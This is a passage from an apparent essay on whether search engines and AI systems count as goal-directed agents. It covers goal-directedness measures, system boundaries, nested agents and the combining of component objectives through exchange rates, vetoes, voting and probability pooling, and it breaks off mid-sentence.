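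This measure avoids the objection by comparing the goal hypothesis with chance rather than with a device rule. The rule that reads the click table gets the same score as a ranker that seeks clicks, because both favour the popular page equally often. So the measure can't show that an agent description adds anything to a device description. Even Shoham's light switch would get the maximum score for giving people the light they want.

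The measure does exclude some empty goals. Any system without randomness counts as perfectly directed towards producing its own outputs, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend choosing outcomes outside the system, such as clicks instead of rankings. A system also scores zero for anything it cannot affect. Oddly, a ranker that always buried the most popular page would score as high for clicks as one that always promoted it. The researchers note that a minus sign could distinguish them.

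Researchers tested the measure in a grid of 40 squares where a program had to reach a goal beside a cliff while wind sometimes blew it off course. When they raised the program's rate of random moves from 10% to 90%, its score for the intended goal fell from 2.4 to less than 0.01. In a second experiment, the program moved as well as possible and the researchers made the goal larger. The score fell from 37.8 for one square to 16.8 for three, then rose slightly to 18.9 for four. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal because many other ways of behaving would also succeed. For example, almost any search engine can find a page that contains the word "Paris", so finding one is little evidence of what the engine pursues.

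MacDermott and colleagues also proved a result that bears on whether Google Search pursues clicks or money. If rankings affected revenue only through clicks, and the observer considered every possible way of valuing clicks and revenue, the ranker would score at least as high for clicks as for revenue. A high score for clicks therefore wouldn't show that clicks are the final goal.

### Newer tests and criticisms

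Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One difficulty is telling a goal from a slightly more specific one. A ranker that seeks clicks may behave for months just like one that seeks clicks from people who will return. Another is that the usual models contain only one agent. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. A similar problem arises with search engines, because website owners rewrite their pages to rank higher.

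Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. The score can still be useful, because two observers who agree on a model can test whether it predicts next month's search rankings.

Failure is also ambiguous, because a system may pursue a goal it lacks the ability to reach. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues for measuring what a system can do and then comparing its performance with the best those abilities allow. By this standard, failing to return local results would not show that a ranker is indifferent to them if it cannot detect the user's location.

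In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model saw a whole maze as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. It made more mistakes in larger and more complicated mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental details.

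The results were less clear when the maze contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. An observer might conclude that the model had a second goal of collecting keys, or that it had learned a habit of treating keys as useful. The researchers also examined the model's internal activity and found a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. They argue that behaviour alone is not enough to show how a system represents and pursues its objectives.

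*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes scoring AI systems on five kinds of observable behaviour: purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. An information agent that watches fares for weeks would probably score higher on commitment than a ranker that handles one query. But this score describes how much a system behaves like an intentional agent, and an observer would still need to check whether the score improves her predictions.

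### Moving the boundary

Before using any of these tests, someone has to decide what belongs to the system. The table applies the test by Kenton and colleagues to the same imaginary ranker with four different boundaries, after users come to prefer page B.

| Inside the boundary | What happens | Agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking rule | It receives new numbers but treats them as before | No |
| The rule and the click table | It puts B first, but would do so even if nobody saw its rankings | No |
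| The rule, the table and automatic retraining | Training produces a new rule | Yes, if training compares what different rankings achieve |
| All of these and the engineers | The engineers test new versions and launch those that work better | Yes |

Kenton and colleagues reach similar conclusions about thermostats. An existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. A trained program whose rules no longer change usually fails this test too, while the process that trained it passes. Much of the goal-directedness of simple systems therefore comes from whatever made them.

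This is an example of what Abel and colleagues call frame-dependence, because the verdict changes with the choice of boundary. The verdict can also change with what counts as adapting, as in the earlier disagreement between two engineers about whether Navboost's rules change.

The result also depends on what is measured. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if a model leaves out a system's real goal, their procedure will label something that leads to that goal as the goal. An observer who records clicks but not revenue could therefore conclude that a search engine pursues clicks when it pursues money. The model's level of detail can also change the number of agents. In one of their examples, a learning program has one part that chooses actions and another that predicts how well they will turn out. A detailed model of the program contains two agents, and a coarser model contains one.

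Once two people agree on the boundary, the outcome and what counts as adapting, an experiment can show that one of them is wrong, so the verdicts are not a matter of taste. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power could also guide the choice of frame. Someone predicting this afternoon's results can usually treat the ranker as fixed, but a forecast for next year has to allow for retraining and new launches.

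### Which tests an outsider could run

An outsider can see what a search engine returns and control her own queries, but she cannot see other people's clicks or change the ranking software.

| Test | Possible from outside? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing agent and device hypotheses | Partly | Predictions that depend on inputs she can see, such as wording and location |
| Making changes that should not matter | Yes | Different versions of a query with the same meaning |
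| Changing the consequences of ranking | Hardly at all | Control over how users respond, or over what they see |
| Scoring goal-directedness | No | The ability to try other rankings on users and measure the outcomes |
| Examining internal activity | No | Access to the model |

For the first test, volunteers in several cities could write down what each hypothesis predicts, then search for "flights to Paris" at the same time. Suppose the device hypothesis includes the rule "favour the nearest place with that name". If the results in Chicago switch to France when a volunteer adds the word "passport", that rule is wrong. But this would not show that Google Search is an agent, because a rule that matches texts by meaning could make the same switch. The volunteers would also need to repeat their searches, since some of them might be in one of Google's live experiments.

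Changing the consequences is much harder from outside Google. A group of volunteers could all click on one result, but their clicks would have little effect on a common query, where many other people are clicking too, and might make the results of a rare query worse for other people. Google could use its live experiments to run the control in which a ranker's choices have no effect.

Information agents are easier to test from outside, because the user supplies the goal and can change the circumstances. The woman in Chicago could mention that one airline's website keeps rejecting her card, without asking for anything to change. An agent trying to find a flight she can book should then give that airline less weight, or look for another site that sells its tickets. If it keeps sending her the airline's fares as before, calling it a price alert will predict its next message at least as well as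 calling it an agent.

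## Agents that have other agents as parts

An information agent that works around an airline's broken website is probably an agent, and the search engine it runs inside may be one too. Some people see nothing odd in an agent having other agents as parts, since an airline acts and so do its managers. Others think that once we have described what the parts do, nothing is left for the whole to do.

### The redundancy argument

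The argument against an agent at the level of the whole has four steps:

1. Whatever Google Search does, one or more of its parts do it.
2. The states and choices of those parts fully explain what they do.
3. An event with one full explanation has no room for another.
4. So an agent called "Google Search" is either a second name for the parts, which makes it redundant, or an extra cause, which counts the same work twice.

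Suppose a woman in Chicago includes "France" in a Google search, but the query interpretation component drops the word, the retrieval component fetches pages about Texas, and the ranker orders them. An engineer who knows this can already explain why she saw pages about Texas, and saying that Google wanted to show them to her adds nothing to the explanation.

Step 3 comes from a debate about minds and brains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives the principle behind it, that an event cannot have more than one sufficient cause. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used a principle of this kind against the view that mental states are distinct from brain states and also cause behaviour. He argued that if the neurons are enough to move the arm, a separate intention to move it plays no part in causing the movement.

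Taken at face value, the argument rules out people as agents as well as search engines, because a person's cells do everything she does. A defender could answer that cells have no goals to compete with the person's own as explanations of what she does, whereas the goals of an airline's managers already explain its fares and cancellations. On this answer, the argument is stronger against airlines than against people, or against search engines, since most of a search engine's parts are plain programs.

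### When the whole makes the difference

In 2009, List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, replied that being enough for an effect is not the same as causing it. On their account a cause makes a difference, and a candidate has to meet two conditions:

- In all relevantly similar situations where the cause is present, the effect is present.
- In all relevantly similar situations where the cause is absent, the effect is absent.

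In an example from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a crimson target. Crimson was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at scarlet too, so the cause is that the target was red. A cause can also be too vague. If a drug cures a patient at doses of 150 mg or more and does nothing at smaller doses, the cause of the recovery is a dose of at least 150 mg. "More than 50 mg" is too vague because it includes doses that don't work, and "exactly 150 mg" is too specific because a larger dose would also have worked.

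List and Menzies's main example is an experiment at Caltech, where researchers recorded neurons in monkeys that reached for one of eight targets. A program predicted the target from average firing rates with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average. If the neurons had fired in a slightly different order, the monkey would still have reached for the same target, so List and Menzies argue that the monkey's intention caused the reach, not the exact firing pattern.

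The same test applies to a ranking component. Suppose most people who search for "flights to Paris" want France, and Google Search puts France first. The cause might be the exact ranker in use, say version 41, or it might be that the system as a whole promotes whatever searchers find useful. Now suppose Google replaces version 41 with a ranker of a different design.

| What replacement rankers do | Is version 41 a cause? | Is the system's aim a cause? |
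|---|---|---|
| They keep France first for as long as the system has the same aim | No | Yes, if France drops when the aim changes |
| They lose France although the aim is the same, because version 41 had a lucky quirk | Yes | No |
| They lose France, but a new ranker is a much more remote possibility than a change in today's conditions | Yes | Yes, if France drops when the aim changes |

The top row reverses the redundancy argument, because the description of the whole identifies the cause and the description of the part is too specific. List and Menzies prove that neither level identifies the cause in every case, so we have to examine the particular system to find out which one does.

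Kim would object that a cause has to produce its effect, and that version 41 did the computing. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what "produce" adds. If it only means "is sufficient for", then a man who takes a contraceptive pill causes himself not to get pregnant. *Difference-Making, Closure, and Exclusion* discusses a principle more favorable to Kim, that anything causally sufficient for an effect is also a cause of it. Version 41 would then be a cause in every row. But the system's aim could also be a cause, so this principle does not make the whole redundant either.

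A bigger difficulty is deciding which situations are similar enough to count. Google changes its software so often that a slightly different ranker is a close possibility. But if engineers tried twenty new rankers and launched the one that kept France first, the result survived because of their choice. With only software inside the boundary, as in the top row, the software would get credit for the engineers' work. A fairer test would use a replacement that nobody had chosen for its results, such as a backup ranker that takes over automatically when version 41 fails.

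Making a difference is also not enough for agency. A traffic jam makes people late whichever cars are in it, but nobody thinks the jam has a goal. So List and Menzies remove an objection to treating the whole as an agent, but showing that it is one still requires a definition of agency and a test.

### Putnam's ban on nesting

Hilary Putnam proposed in 1967 that pain is a functional state, defined by its links to inputs, outputs and other states rather than by what the creature is made of. On this view, a creature that can feel pain needs the right organisation, which probably includes preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors for damage. Putnam also proposed that no creature that can feel pain divides into parts that each have this kind of organisation (*The nature of mental states*, 1975, a reprint of the 1967 paper).

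Putnam proposes that nothing that feels pain can have parts that also feel pain, in order to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single thing that feels pain. He gives no independent reason for this condition, and it has strange results. If biologists found that each of a woman's cells could feel pain, the condition would imply that she could not, although nothing about her had changed.

A similar ban for agency would say that no agent divides into parts that are all agents. This may not apply to Google Search, because the index is not an agent. But someone could group the index with an information agent and count them as one part, so whether the ban applied would depend on how a person divided the system.

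A better reason to reject a ban on nested agents is that it would make a system's agency depend on differences in its parts that don't affect its behavior. Suppose Google Search passes every test for agency while all its parts are plain programs, and engineers then replace each part with a small agent that does the same job. Users see the same results, the system adapts to changes exactly as before, and every prediction about it stays the same. Under the ban, Google Search would nevertheless stop being an agent.

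Pain is different because it matters how many subjects feel it. If both the swarm and the bees could suffer, someone adding up the suffering would need to know whether to count the swarm in addition to the bees. Agency, as defined here, does not require experience. List (2021) makes the same distinction, treating some AI systems as goal-directed agents while calling their consciousness "very hypothetical".

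Someone who treats both a whole and its parts as agents can count the same action twice, but that is a mistake in adding, not a reason to deny that the whole exists. A shop that sells a pack of 52 cards should not charge for the pack and then for each card. Likewise, if an airline's sales manager cuts a fare on the airline's behalf, that is one fare cut, and a forecaster who subtracts it once for the manager and again for the airline will get the price wrong.

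### Groups, teams and holons

List and Philip Pettit, in their work on group agents, set three conditions for any agent. It must represent how things are, have motivations about how they should be, and be able to act on both when the world falls short. An airline can meet these conditions with its booking records, its adopted business plan and the staff who carry it out. A crowd leaving a stadium can't, because it lacks the necessary organisation, even though everyone in it is an agent. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, accordingly restricts group agency to certain organised collectives. List's 2021 paper extends the comparison to AI, on the grounds that companies and AI systems are non-human, pursue goals and affect the social world.

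Google Search has many representations, including the index, the Knowledge Graph and the click records, and it can clearly act. It is less clear whether the software as a whole has motivations. An airline's board can adopt a plan that binds both the sales manager and the safety manager, but no public evidence shows that any part of the search software adopts plans that bind the other parts. Google's managers do this for the company, so the company meets the conditions for agency more easily than the software does. Even a board may not make a company's decisions consistent, since majority votes on related questions can contradict each other.

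Software engineers more readily accept agents made of other agents. *On agent-based software engineering* (Jennings, 2000) describes factories in which each part on the production line has a program that tries to get it to the end with the right work done, and each machine has a program that tries to keep it busy. The programs negotiate over which job comes next. When a machine joins two parts, their programs form a team, and machines further down the line deal with the team as one unit. If a faulty machine ruins one of the parts, the rest of the team negotiates for a replacement.

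Jennings treats either the team or its members as the basic units, depending on what the observer wants to know. A scheduler planning tomorrow's work can treat the team as one unit, but a mechanic looking for the program that missed its slot has to look at the members individually.

The choice is not completely free, though. Jennings notes that components inside a subsystem typically interact at least ten times as often as separate subsystems do. An engineer at Google could count the messages between components and see where they cluster. If the ranking components exchanged thousands of messages for each one they sent to the ad auction, it would be odd to treat ranking and the auction as one tightly connected unit. These counts would help find the boundaries but would not show that anything inside them was an agent, because the parts of a car engine also interact more with each other than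 with the radio.

Jennings also distinguishes sub-agents from ordinary components by whether they control their own behaviour. An agent can accept a request, refuse it or negotiate, while an ordinary piece of code does whatever other code calls on it to do. By this standard the click predictor is not a sub-agent, since it returns a number whenever the auction code calls it.

Other researchers ask how much of that control an agent gives up when it joins a group. Gerber, Siekmann and Vierke (1999), in *Holonic Multi-Agent Systems*, describe agents that surrender part of their autonomy and merge into a "super-agent", or holon, which looks from outside like a single agent. They also propose methods for forming holons and rearranging them while they run. The surrender can be slight or complete:

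| Arrangement | What the members keep | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Federation | Their own goals and nearly all their decisions | Airlines that sell seats on each other's flights |
| Group with a head | Some decisions, while one member speaks for all and settles the rest | An orchestrator and its sub-agents |
| Full merger | Nothing separate | Two planning programs that engineers rewrite as one |

Agents within agents occur mainly in the middle of this range, because a full merger leaves no sub-agents and a very loose federation may not form a larger agent. Schillo and Fischer, in *A Taxonomy of Autonomy in Multiagent Organisation*, add that the members' autonomy limits how deeply groups can nest. A sales manager, for example, cannot give two airlines the final say over the same fare. A component with no decisions to surrender, such as a ranking component that serves both Google and a competitor,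 can more easily belong to two groups.

### Users as working parts

The parts discussed so far have been programs or employees, but Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo, in *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, also count a platform's users as parts of it. They call such a system a "social machine", a machine in which people carry out some of the tasks and an interface structures how they interact. The idea is older than computers. On Ford's assembly line, workers and equipment together cut the time to build a Model T from 12 hours to about 90 minutes. It didn't matter which worker stood at which station, provided each did the job in the same way, and workers didn't need to know what the finished car looked like.

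Their standard example is the ESP game, one of a class of games that produce useful work. The software pairs strangers at random and shows both the same picture. The players cannot communicate, and they score when they type the same word, so the best strategy is to type the most obvious description. If the picture shows a dog on a beach, "dog" is more likely to score than "loyalty". The players want points, and as a by-product the game builds a large collection of accurately labelled pictures, of the kind an image search engine needs.

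A common estimate is that 5,000 people playing the game can label more than 400 million pictures in a month. That comes to 160,000 pictures for each pair of players, or nearly four a minute, day and night. Nobody plays continuously for a month, so the estimate makes sense only as a projection for 5,000 places kept filled by different players.

Cristianini and colleagues conclude that a system made up of other agents can have a goal that its participants do not share or even know about. Their example is recommender systems, where people look for something to watch while the system as a whole increases advertising revenue. No one person or program is in charge, and Cristianini and colleagues attribute the system's intelligence to the interaction of all its parts.

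The ESP game shows that people pursuing one goal can reliably produce something else, in this case picture labels. It is less clear that producing good labels is the game's own goal. Suppose players agreed online to type "cat" for every picture. Scores would rise sharply, the labels would become worthless, and software that only matches words would keep running as before. The game's designers would notice and change the rules. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the game and its designers together look like an agent that wants good labels, while the game and its players do not.

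A recommender that learns does better on this test because it changes what it shows when viewers respond differently. But that adaptation happens in the learning software, and it would happen whether or not an observer called the viewers parts of the system.

### Searchers, site owners and advertisers

Google Search depends on three groups of people who do not work for Google.

| Group | What they contribute | What they want | What limits them |
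|---|---|---|---|
| Searchers | Queries and clicks | An answer | The page offers them a short list, but they can ignore it or leave |
| Site owners | Pages | Visitors | They write what they like, and Google decides where it appears |
| Advertisers | Bids and ads | Customers | They must bid under the auction's rules |

A system's dependence on people is a poor reason to count them as parts of it. Google Search also depends on power stations, and a thermostat would be useless without changes in the weather. There is a better case for counting assembly-line workers as parts of the line, because it determines what they do from minute to minute. Of the people Google Search depends on, advertisers come closest to this, since they can affect its ad auction only through the bids and ads it accepts. But each advertiser sets its own budget and can spend it with another company.

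Site owners are the weakest candidates for parts of Google Search, since many of them try to manipulate its rankings. The owner of the motel in Paris, Texas, might add the phrase "flights to Paris" to every page. He never agreed to serve Google Search and takes no instructions from it, unlike a corrupt employee, who can work against a company while still being part of it. It is simpler to describe the motel owner as an adversary in Google Search's environment.

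Searchers are harder to place because they have two roles. When the woman in Chicago looks for a flight, she is outside the system and receives its results. But the system records her clicks, and next month they help rank pages for a man in Boston. On the Bristol researchers' account, she has then done some of the system's work, although she doesn't know or care about his search. It may be clearer to count her recorded clicks, but not the woman herself, as part of the system.

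A wide boundary also makes a system's goals harder to measure. An agent needs an environment to sense and act on, and MacDermott and colleagues advised measuring a system's goals by outcomes outside it. If the system includes searchers, their clicks are internal events, like messages between two components, and no longer count as outside outcomes. If it also includes advertisers, the same is true of revenue. A system that includes all three groups contains most of what Google Search appears to be trying to affect, so an observer would have to find another goal for it.

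For predicting search results, all three groups belong outside the system. Someone who studies how rumours spread has a reason to draw the boundary differently, because a rumour may depend on a loop in which people click, the ranker promotes what they clicked on, and site owners write more of it. That loop can be worth studying as one system even if it is not one agent.

### An orchestrator and its temporary helpers

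Suppose the woman asks an assistant to arrange a trip to Paris for under $1,500. Its orchestrator starts three sub-agents, one to find flights, one to find hotels and one to check the total cost. The hotel sub-agent crashes after ten minutes, and the orchestrator starts another. By four o'clock the trip is booked and all the sub-agents have shut down. Four programs are running most of the time, five run in total, and the team might count as one more agent.

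The hotel program's crash resembles the ranker's replacement on a smaller scale, and nobody at the provider stepped in. The trip still got booked because something at a higher level than the hotel program kept the goal and found another way to reach it. Saying that the hotel program wanted a cheap room doesn't explain the booking, since that program had stopped running.

Seeing what happens when the orchestrator crashes would help decide whether the goal belongs to the orchestrator or to the whole team. If all work stops, the orchestrator is the agent and the sub-agents are closer to tools it uses. If the sub-agents finish the job from shared notes, or start a new orchestrator that finishes it, there is a good case that the team is itself an agent.

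A "hotel agent" that receives one question, returns one paragraph and then stops is an ordinary component, even if it is called an agent. It is more plausibly an agent in its own right if it runs several searches, changes its approach when one fails, and can report that no decent hotel fits the budget instead of returning a bad one.

The team lasts only an afternoon, which is too short for Franklin and Graesser to count it as a single agent, though Jennings allows for groups that exist just long enough to provide one service. The team's short life hardly matters to someone predicting what it will do that afternoon, but it matters more to someone who finds a wrong booking a month later and wants to question whatever made it.

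### Whether "agentic AI" needs several agents

In 2026, the number of agents in a system became part of a dispute over the regulatory term "agentic AI". *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven official and academic attempts to define the term. It reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes agentic AI from "AI agents" and reserves the term for an orchestrator that coordinates several communicating sub-agents. The supervisor's description appears on its website and is not legally binding.

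Osmond and Jego call the distinction technically inaccurate. In their view, a single system that has tools and pursues a goal on its own is already agentic, and coordinating other agents is an advanced feature that some of these systems have. They rely on documentation from companies that build such systems, including Anthropic and Google Cloud.

That documentation is good evidence of how developers use the word, but a regulator can define a term differently without making a technical error. The practical objection is more convincing. A rule that covered only orchestrators would exclude a program that booked the whole trip by itself, even if it had the same access to the woman's bank card. A company could also avoid the rule by merging its three sub-agents into one program.

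Osmond and Jego's proposed definition lists "other agents" alongside tools and external systems as things an agentic system can have access to. By that definition, the hotel program would be something the assistant uses, not a part of it. This would greatly affect a count of how many agents the provider is running, but it makes little difference to a rule about what a system can do.

### Many services and no single agent

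Drexler's 2019 report presents AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a limited task and delivers a result. Together, the services could do whatever a single general-purpose agent could, including develop new services, without sharing an overall goal. On this view, "Google Search" names a collection of services, as "the high street" names a collection of shops, and the individual services do what people say Google Search does.

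The description of an agent made up of other agents fits some of Google Search well. Ranking and the ad auction have different objectives, and if the auction failed, the links could still appear without ads. A service can also contain an agent without being one, so an information agent that watches fares for weeks doesn't show that the whole service is an agent.

However, Drexler's argument is mainly about what designers can build. He shows that a very capable system need not be one agent, but a particular system could still be one. Services that share data can also affect each other in ways that a list of the services leaves out. Jennings counts this among the main drawbacks of building software from agents, because predicting what the whole will do from its parts is extremely hard and sometimes impossible.

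In *The Definition of AI in Terms of Multi Agent Systems*, Dobrev (2012) proves that any model of a world with several agents has an equivalent with only one, so we cannot choose between one agent and many on mathematical grounds alone. In the equivalent model, the rules that the other agents follow become part of the rules of the world. For example, a program playing noughts and crosses can assume that an opponent places the noughts, or that noughts appear after each of its moves, and both models can predict the same games. Dobrev prefers to include the opponent because that model is usually simpler and easier to find, but he warns that people overdo this, for example by inventing agents to explain the weather.

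Dobrev's proof keeps one agent and treats the others as part of its surroundings. It shows that a model with the wrong number of agents can still fit all the data, but not that several services can always be treated as a single agent. When models with different numbers of agents fit the data, we have to choose between them by simplicity. A site owner who wants to predict his position in the results will probably find one opponent called Google easier to reason about than a dozen services.

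Google could run a more direct experiment by weakening one component and watching whether the others make up for it. When someone opens a window in a heated house, the boiler runs for longer because the system is regulating the temperature. Suppose Google made the click predictor worse, so that the auction picked less profitable ads. If page assembly then showed more ads until revenue recovered, without any engineer's help, that would be evidence of a goal that belongs to the system and not just to its parts. If revenue stayed down until a person noticed, Drexler's description would fit better, at least for revenue.

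## Checking whether the parts' goals combine into one

People outside Google can't weaken a component of its search engine to see whether the others compensate, but if they know what each component scores highly, they can work out how the system would behave under a particular rule for combining the scores. Depending on the rule, the same components can produce a system with one stable goal or one whose preferences form a cycle, ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A.

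Suppose three pages compete for first place in the results for "flights to Paris". The numbers are invented.

| Page | Relevance | Revenue | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 2 | Second |
| Q | 0.7 | 5 | Third |
| R | 0.6 | 4 | First |

In a hypothetical search engine, one component scores relevance, another estimates revenue, and a third ranks pages by how recently their owners updated them. A component "prefers" a page only in the sense that it scores or ranks that page higher. Google denies that revenue affects its ordinary results, so the example illustrates combining objectives in general, not Google's ranker.

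### A fixed exchange rate

Leave freshness aside for now. The simplest rule adds the other two scores after converting revenue into relevance points:

score = relevance + rate × revenue

The rate is the amount of relevance the system will give up for one more unit of revenue.

| Rate | P | Q | R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 | P, Q, R |
| 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.00 | Q, P, R |
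| 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.70 | 1.40 | Q, R, P |

P and Q tie at a rate of about 0.067, where 0.9 + 2 × rate = 0.7 + 5 × rate. P ranks first below that rate and Q ranks first above it. R overtakes P at a rate of 0.15, but it never ranks first because Q beats it on both scores.

At any fixed rate of exchange between relevance and revenue, the whole system has one consistent ranking, and the score works as a utility function. This is the best case for treating the system as one agent, because an observer can use a few choices to predict others. If the system ranks Q above P and P above R, the observer can infer a rate between 0.067 and 0.15 points of relevance per unit of revenue. She can then predict that the system will give up 0.1 points of relevance for two more units of revenue, or 0.05 points per unit, but won't give up 0.4 points, or 0.2 per unit.

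If those predictions fail, the rate may vary by topic, perhaps because engineers set it lower for medical questions than for flights. A system that follows a stable rule like this could still have a single, more complicated goal, provided she could state the rule beforehand.

Consistency is not enough for agency, however, since the ad auction's formula also produces a consistent ranking.

### A veto for each component

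Now suppose there is no exchange rate. A new page can replace the one in first place only if neither relevance nor revenue falls.

Replacing R with Q raises both scores, so the system makes that change. Replacing P with Q or R would lower relevance, and replacing Q or R with P would lower revenue, so the system never makes those changes. If P starts in first place, it stays there, but if Q or R starts there, Q ends up first. Two identical copies of the software could therefore settle on different pages because their crawlers found the pages in a different order.

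The AI researcher John Wentworth, in *Why Subagents?* (2019), describes a committee of two choosing a pizza topping. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and any change needs both to agree, so the committee keeps whichever topping it already has.

This differs from indifference. If the search system were indifferent between P and Q, a tiny improvement to Q would make it switch. But if Q's relevance rose from 0.70 to 0.71, the relevance component would still block the switch.

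No utility function fits these choices if "no preference" means equal utility. P would need the same utility as both Q and R, which would make Q and R equal, yet the system switches from R to Q. Wentworth argued that such a system doesn't necessarily waste anything or leave itself open to exploitation. He also showed that a committee whose members each have a veto can represent any set of preferences without cycles over finitely many options, and two members are enough for the three pages here.

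Being able to represent a system as a group of sub-agents does not show that the sub-agents exist. One line of code that prevents either score from being lowered would produce the same behavior without them. The system might still count as one agent under a definition that allows gaps in its preferences, but it would have no preference between pages P and Q independent of which one it already has.

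Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such gaps are harmless. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and a co-author argue that committee members can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some vetoes. Suppose 100 results pages have R on top, with P as the only available replacement, and another 200 have P on top, with Q as the only available replacement. The vetoes block all 300 changes. Under a deal, the revenue component lets P replace R on all 100 pages, and the relevance component lets Q replace P on a random half of the other 200.

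| | Pages with P on top | With Q | With R | Total relevance | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With vetoes | 200 | 0 | 100 | 240 | 800 |
| With the deal | 200 | 100 | 0 | 250 | 900 |

P is on top as often as before, and Q has replaced R on 100 pages, a change both components prefer. The random half matters because if the relevance component gave way every time, total relevance would fall to 230 and that component would gain nothing from the deal.

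Under the full deal, which leaves no veto on either change, Q ranks above P and P above R. An exchange rate between 0.067 and 0.15 gives the same order. Wentworth and his co-author conclude that a committee whose members can make such deals has a reason to become a single utility maximiser.

Wentworth and his co-author call the argument informal. It assumes that the members expect the same offers and that options arrive one at a time, since a ranker that could compare all three pages at once would replace R with Q directly. The bigger problem for a search engine is that its ranking components can't negotiate. Wentworth and his co-author suggest that a designer or a training process could set the terms beforehand. At Google, engineers would presumably do this, in effect choosing an exchange rate between the components' goals.

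### A majority vote

Suppose instead that the freshness component joins in, and each component has one vote on every pair of pages.

| Contest | Relevance | Revenue | Freshness | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P or Q | P | Q | P | P |
| Q or R | Q | Q | R | Q |
| R or P | P | R | R | R |

Page P beats page Q, Q beats R, and R beats P. A system that kept replacing its top page with whichever page beats it would never stop, and if each change used computing time, it would keep using more to return to the page it started with. No utility function can describe this, because it would have to give P a higher number than Q, Q a higher number than R, and R a higher number than P.

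A real system would probably stop after two contests, in which case the page that skips the first one always wins. If P meets Q first, P wins and then loses to R. If Q meets R first, Q wins and then loses to P. R can therefore win even though Q is more relevant and earns more. An observer who knew all three components' preferences couldn't predict the winner without knowing the schedule, so the person who wrote the schedule has more influence over the result than any component. Of the three rules, voting gives the least reason to speak of what the whole system wants.

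List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, study the same difficulty for yes-or-no judgements, which they call the discursive dilemma. In one example, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two, so all three vote against the sacrifice even though every condition has majority support. If the group decides every question by majority vote, it accepts all three conditions but unanimously rejects the sacrifice.

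The three search components fall into a similar pattern when they judge two rankings and then both together:

| | P above Q? | Q above R? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue | No | Yes | No |
| Freshness | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

List and Pettit prove that majority voting is only one of many rules with this fault. They assume a group of at least two members who judge at least two independent statements, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. Each member is complete, which means accepting every statement or its negation. Each is also consistent, and accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts. No rule can guarantee group judgements that meet the same standards and also satisfy these conditions:

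- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of judgements that such members could hold.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a statement depends only on the members' judgements on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

List and Pettit (2004) compare this theorem with two established results about combining preferences, the kind of problem that the voting cycle illustrates.

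The theorem allows for consistent groups, but each of them has to give something up. A fixed exchange rate uses the size of the scores, so it falls outside the theorem, which covers only acceptance and rejection. The veto rule resembles giving up completeness, where the group accepts only what every member accepts. This works less well as the group grows. If the freshness component also had a veto, it would block even the change from R to Q, because R is fresher, and the system would never change its top page. List and Pettit say such groups are in "suspended animation".

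A group can give up anonymity, the condition that all members count equally, by letting one member decide. The group is then consistent, but if Google's relevance component were that member, "Google wants P" would just mean that the component prefers P.

Giving up systematicity means voting on some questions and deducing the rest. If the components vote only on P against Q and on Q against R, the result is P, Q, R, which is the relevance component's ranking. Voting on Q against R and on R against P gives the revenue component's ranking, and voting on R against P and on P against Q gives the freshness component's. Whoever chooses the questions decides which component's ranking the system adopts.

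The last practical option is to hope that the components happen to disagree in a way that doesn't create a cycle. If the freshness component ranked the pages Q, P, R, its ranking would fall between the other two, and majority voting would produce that same ranking. Engineers could hardly count on this for billions of searches a day.

All three components have consistent rankings, and inconsistency arises only when the system combines them. Evidence that each part of Google Search pursues its objective coherently is therefore not evidence that the whole system does.

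### Pooling probabilities

Components can also combine without votes or vetoes if each one gives every outcome a probability. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) treat an agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes and assume it favours the outcomes to which it gives higher probabilities. They define an outcome's utility as the logarithm of its probability, because engineers train most modern neural networks to give real data a high log probability.

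To combine several agents, they multiply the probabilities, each raised to the power of a weight, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

pool(o) = p₁(o)^w₁ × p₂(o)^w₂ × … ÷ Z

Here o is an outcome, the weights add up to 1, and Z is the rescaling constant. This is called logarithmic pooling because taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum. The weights work much like the exchange rate between relevance and revenue, but they apply to log probabilities.

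A member gains from joining if the pool does better, by that member's own utilities, than its own probabilities would:

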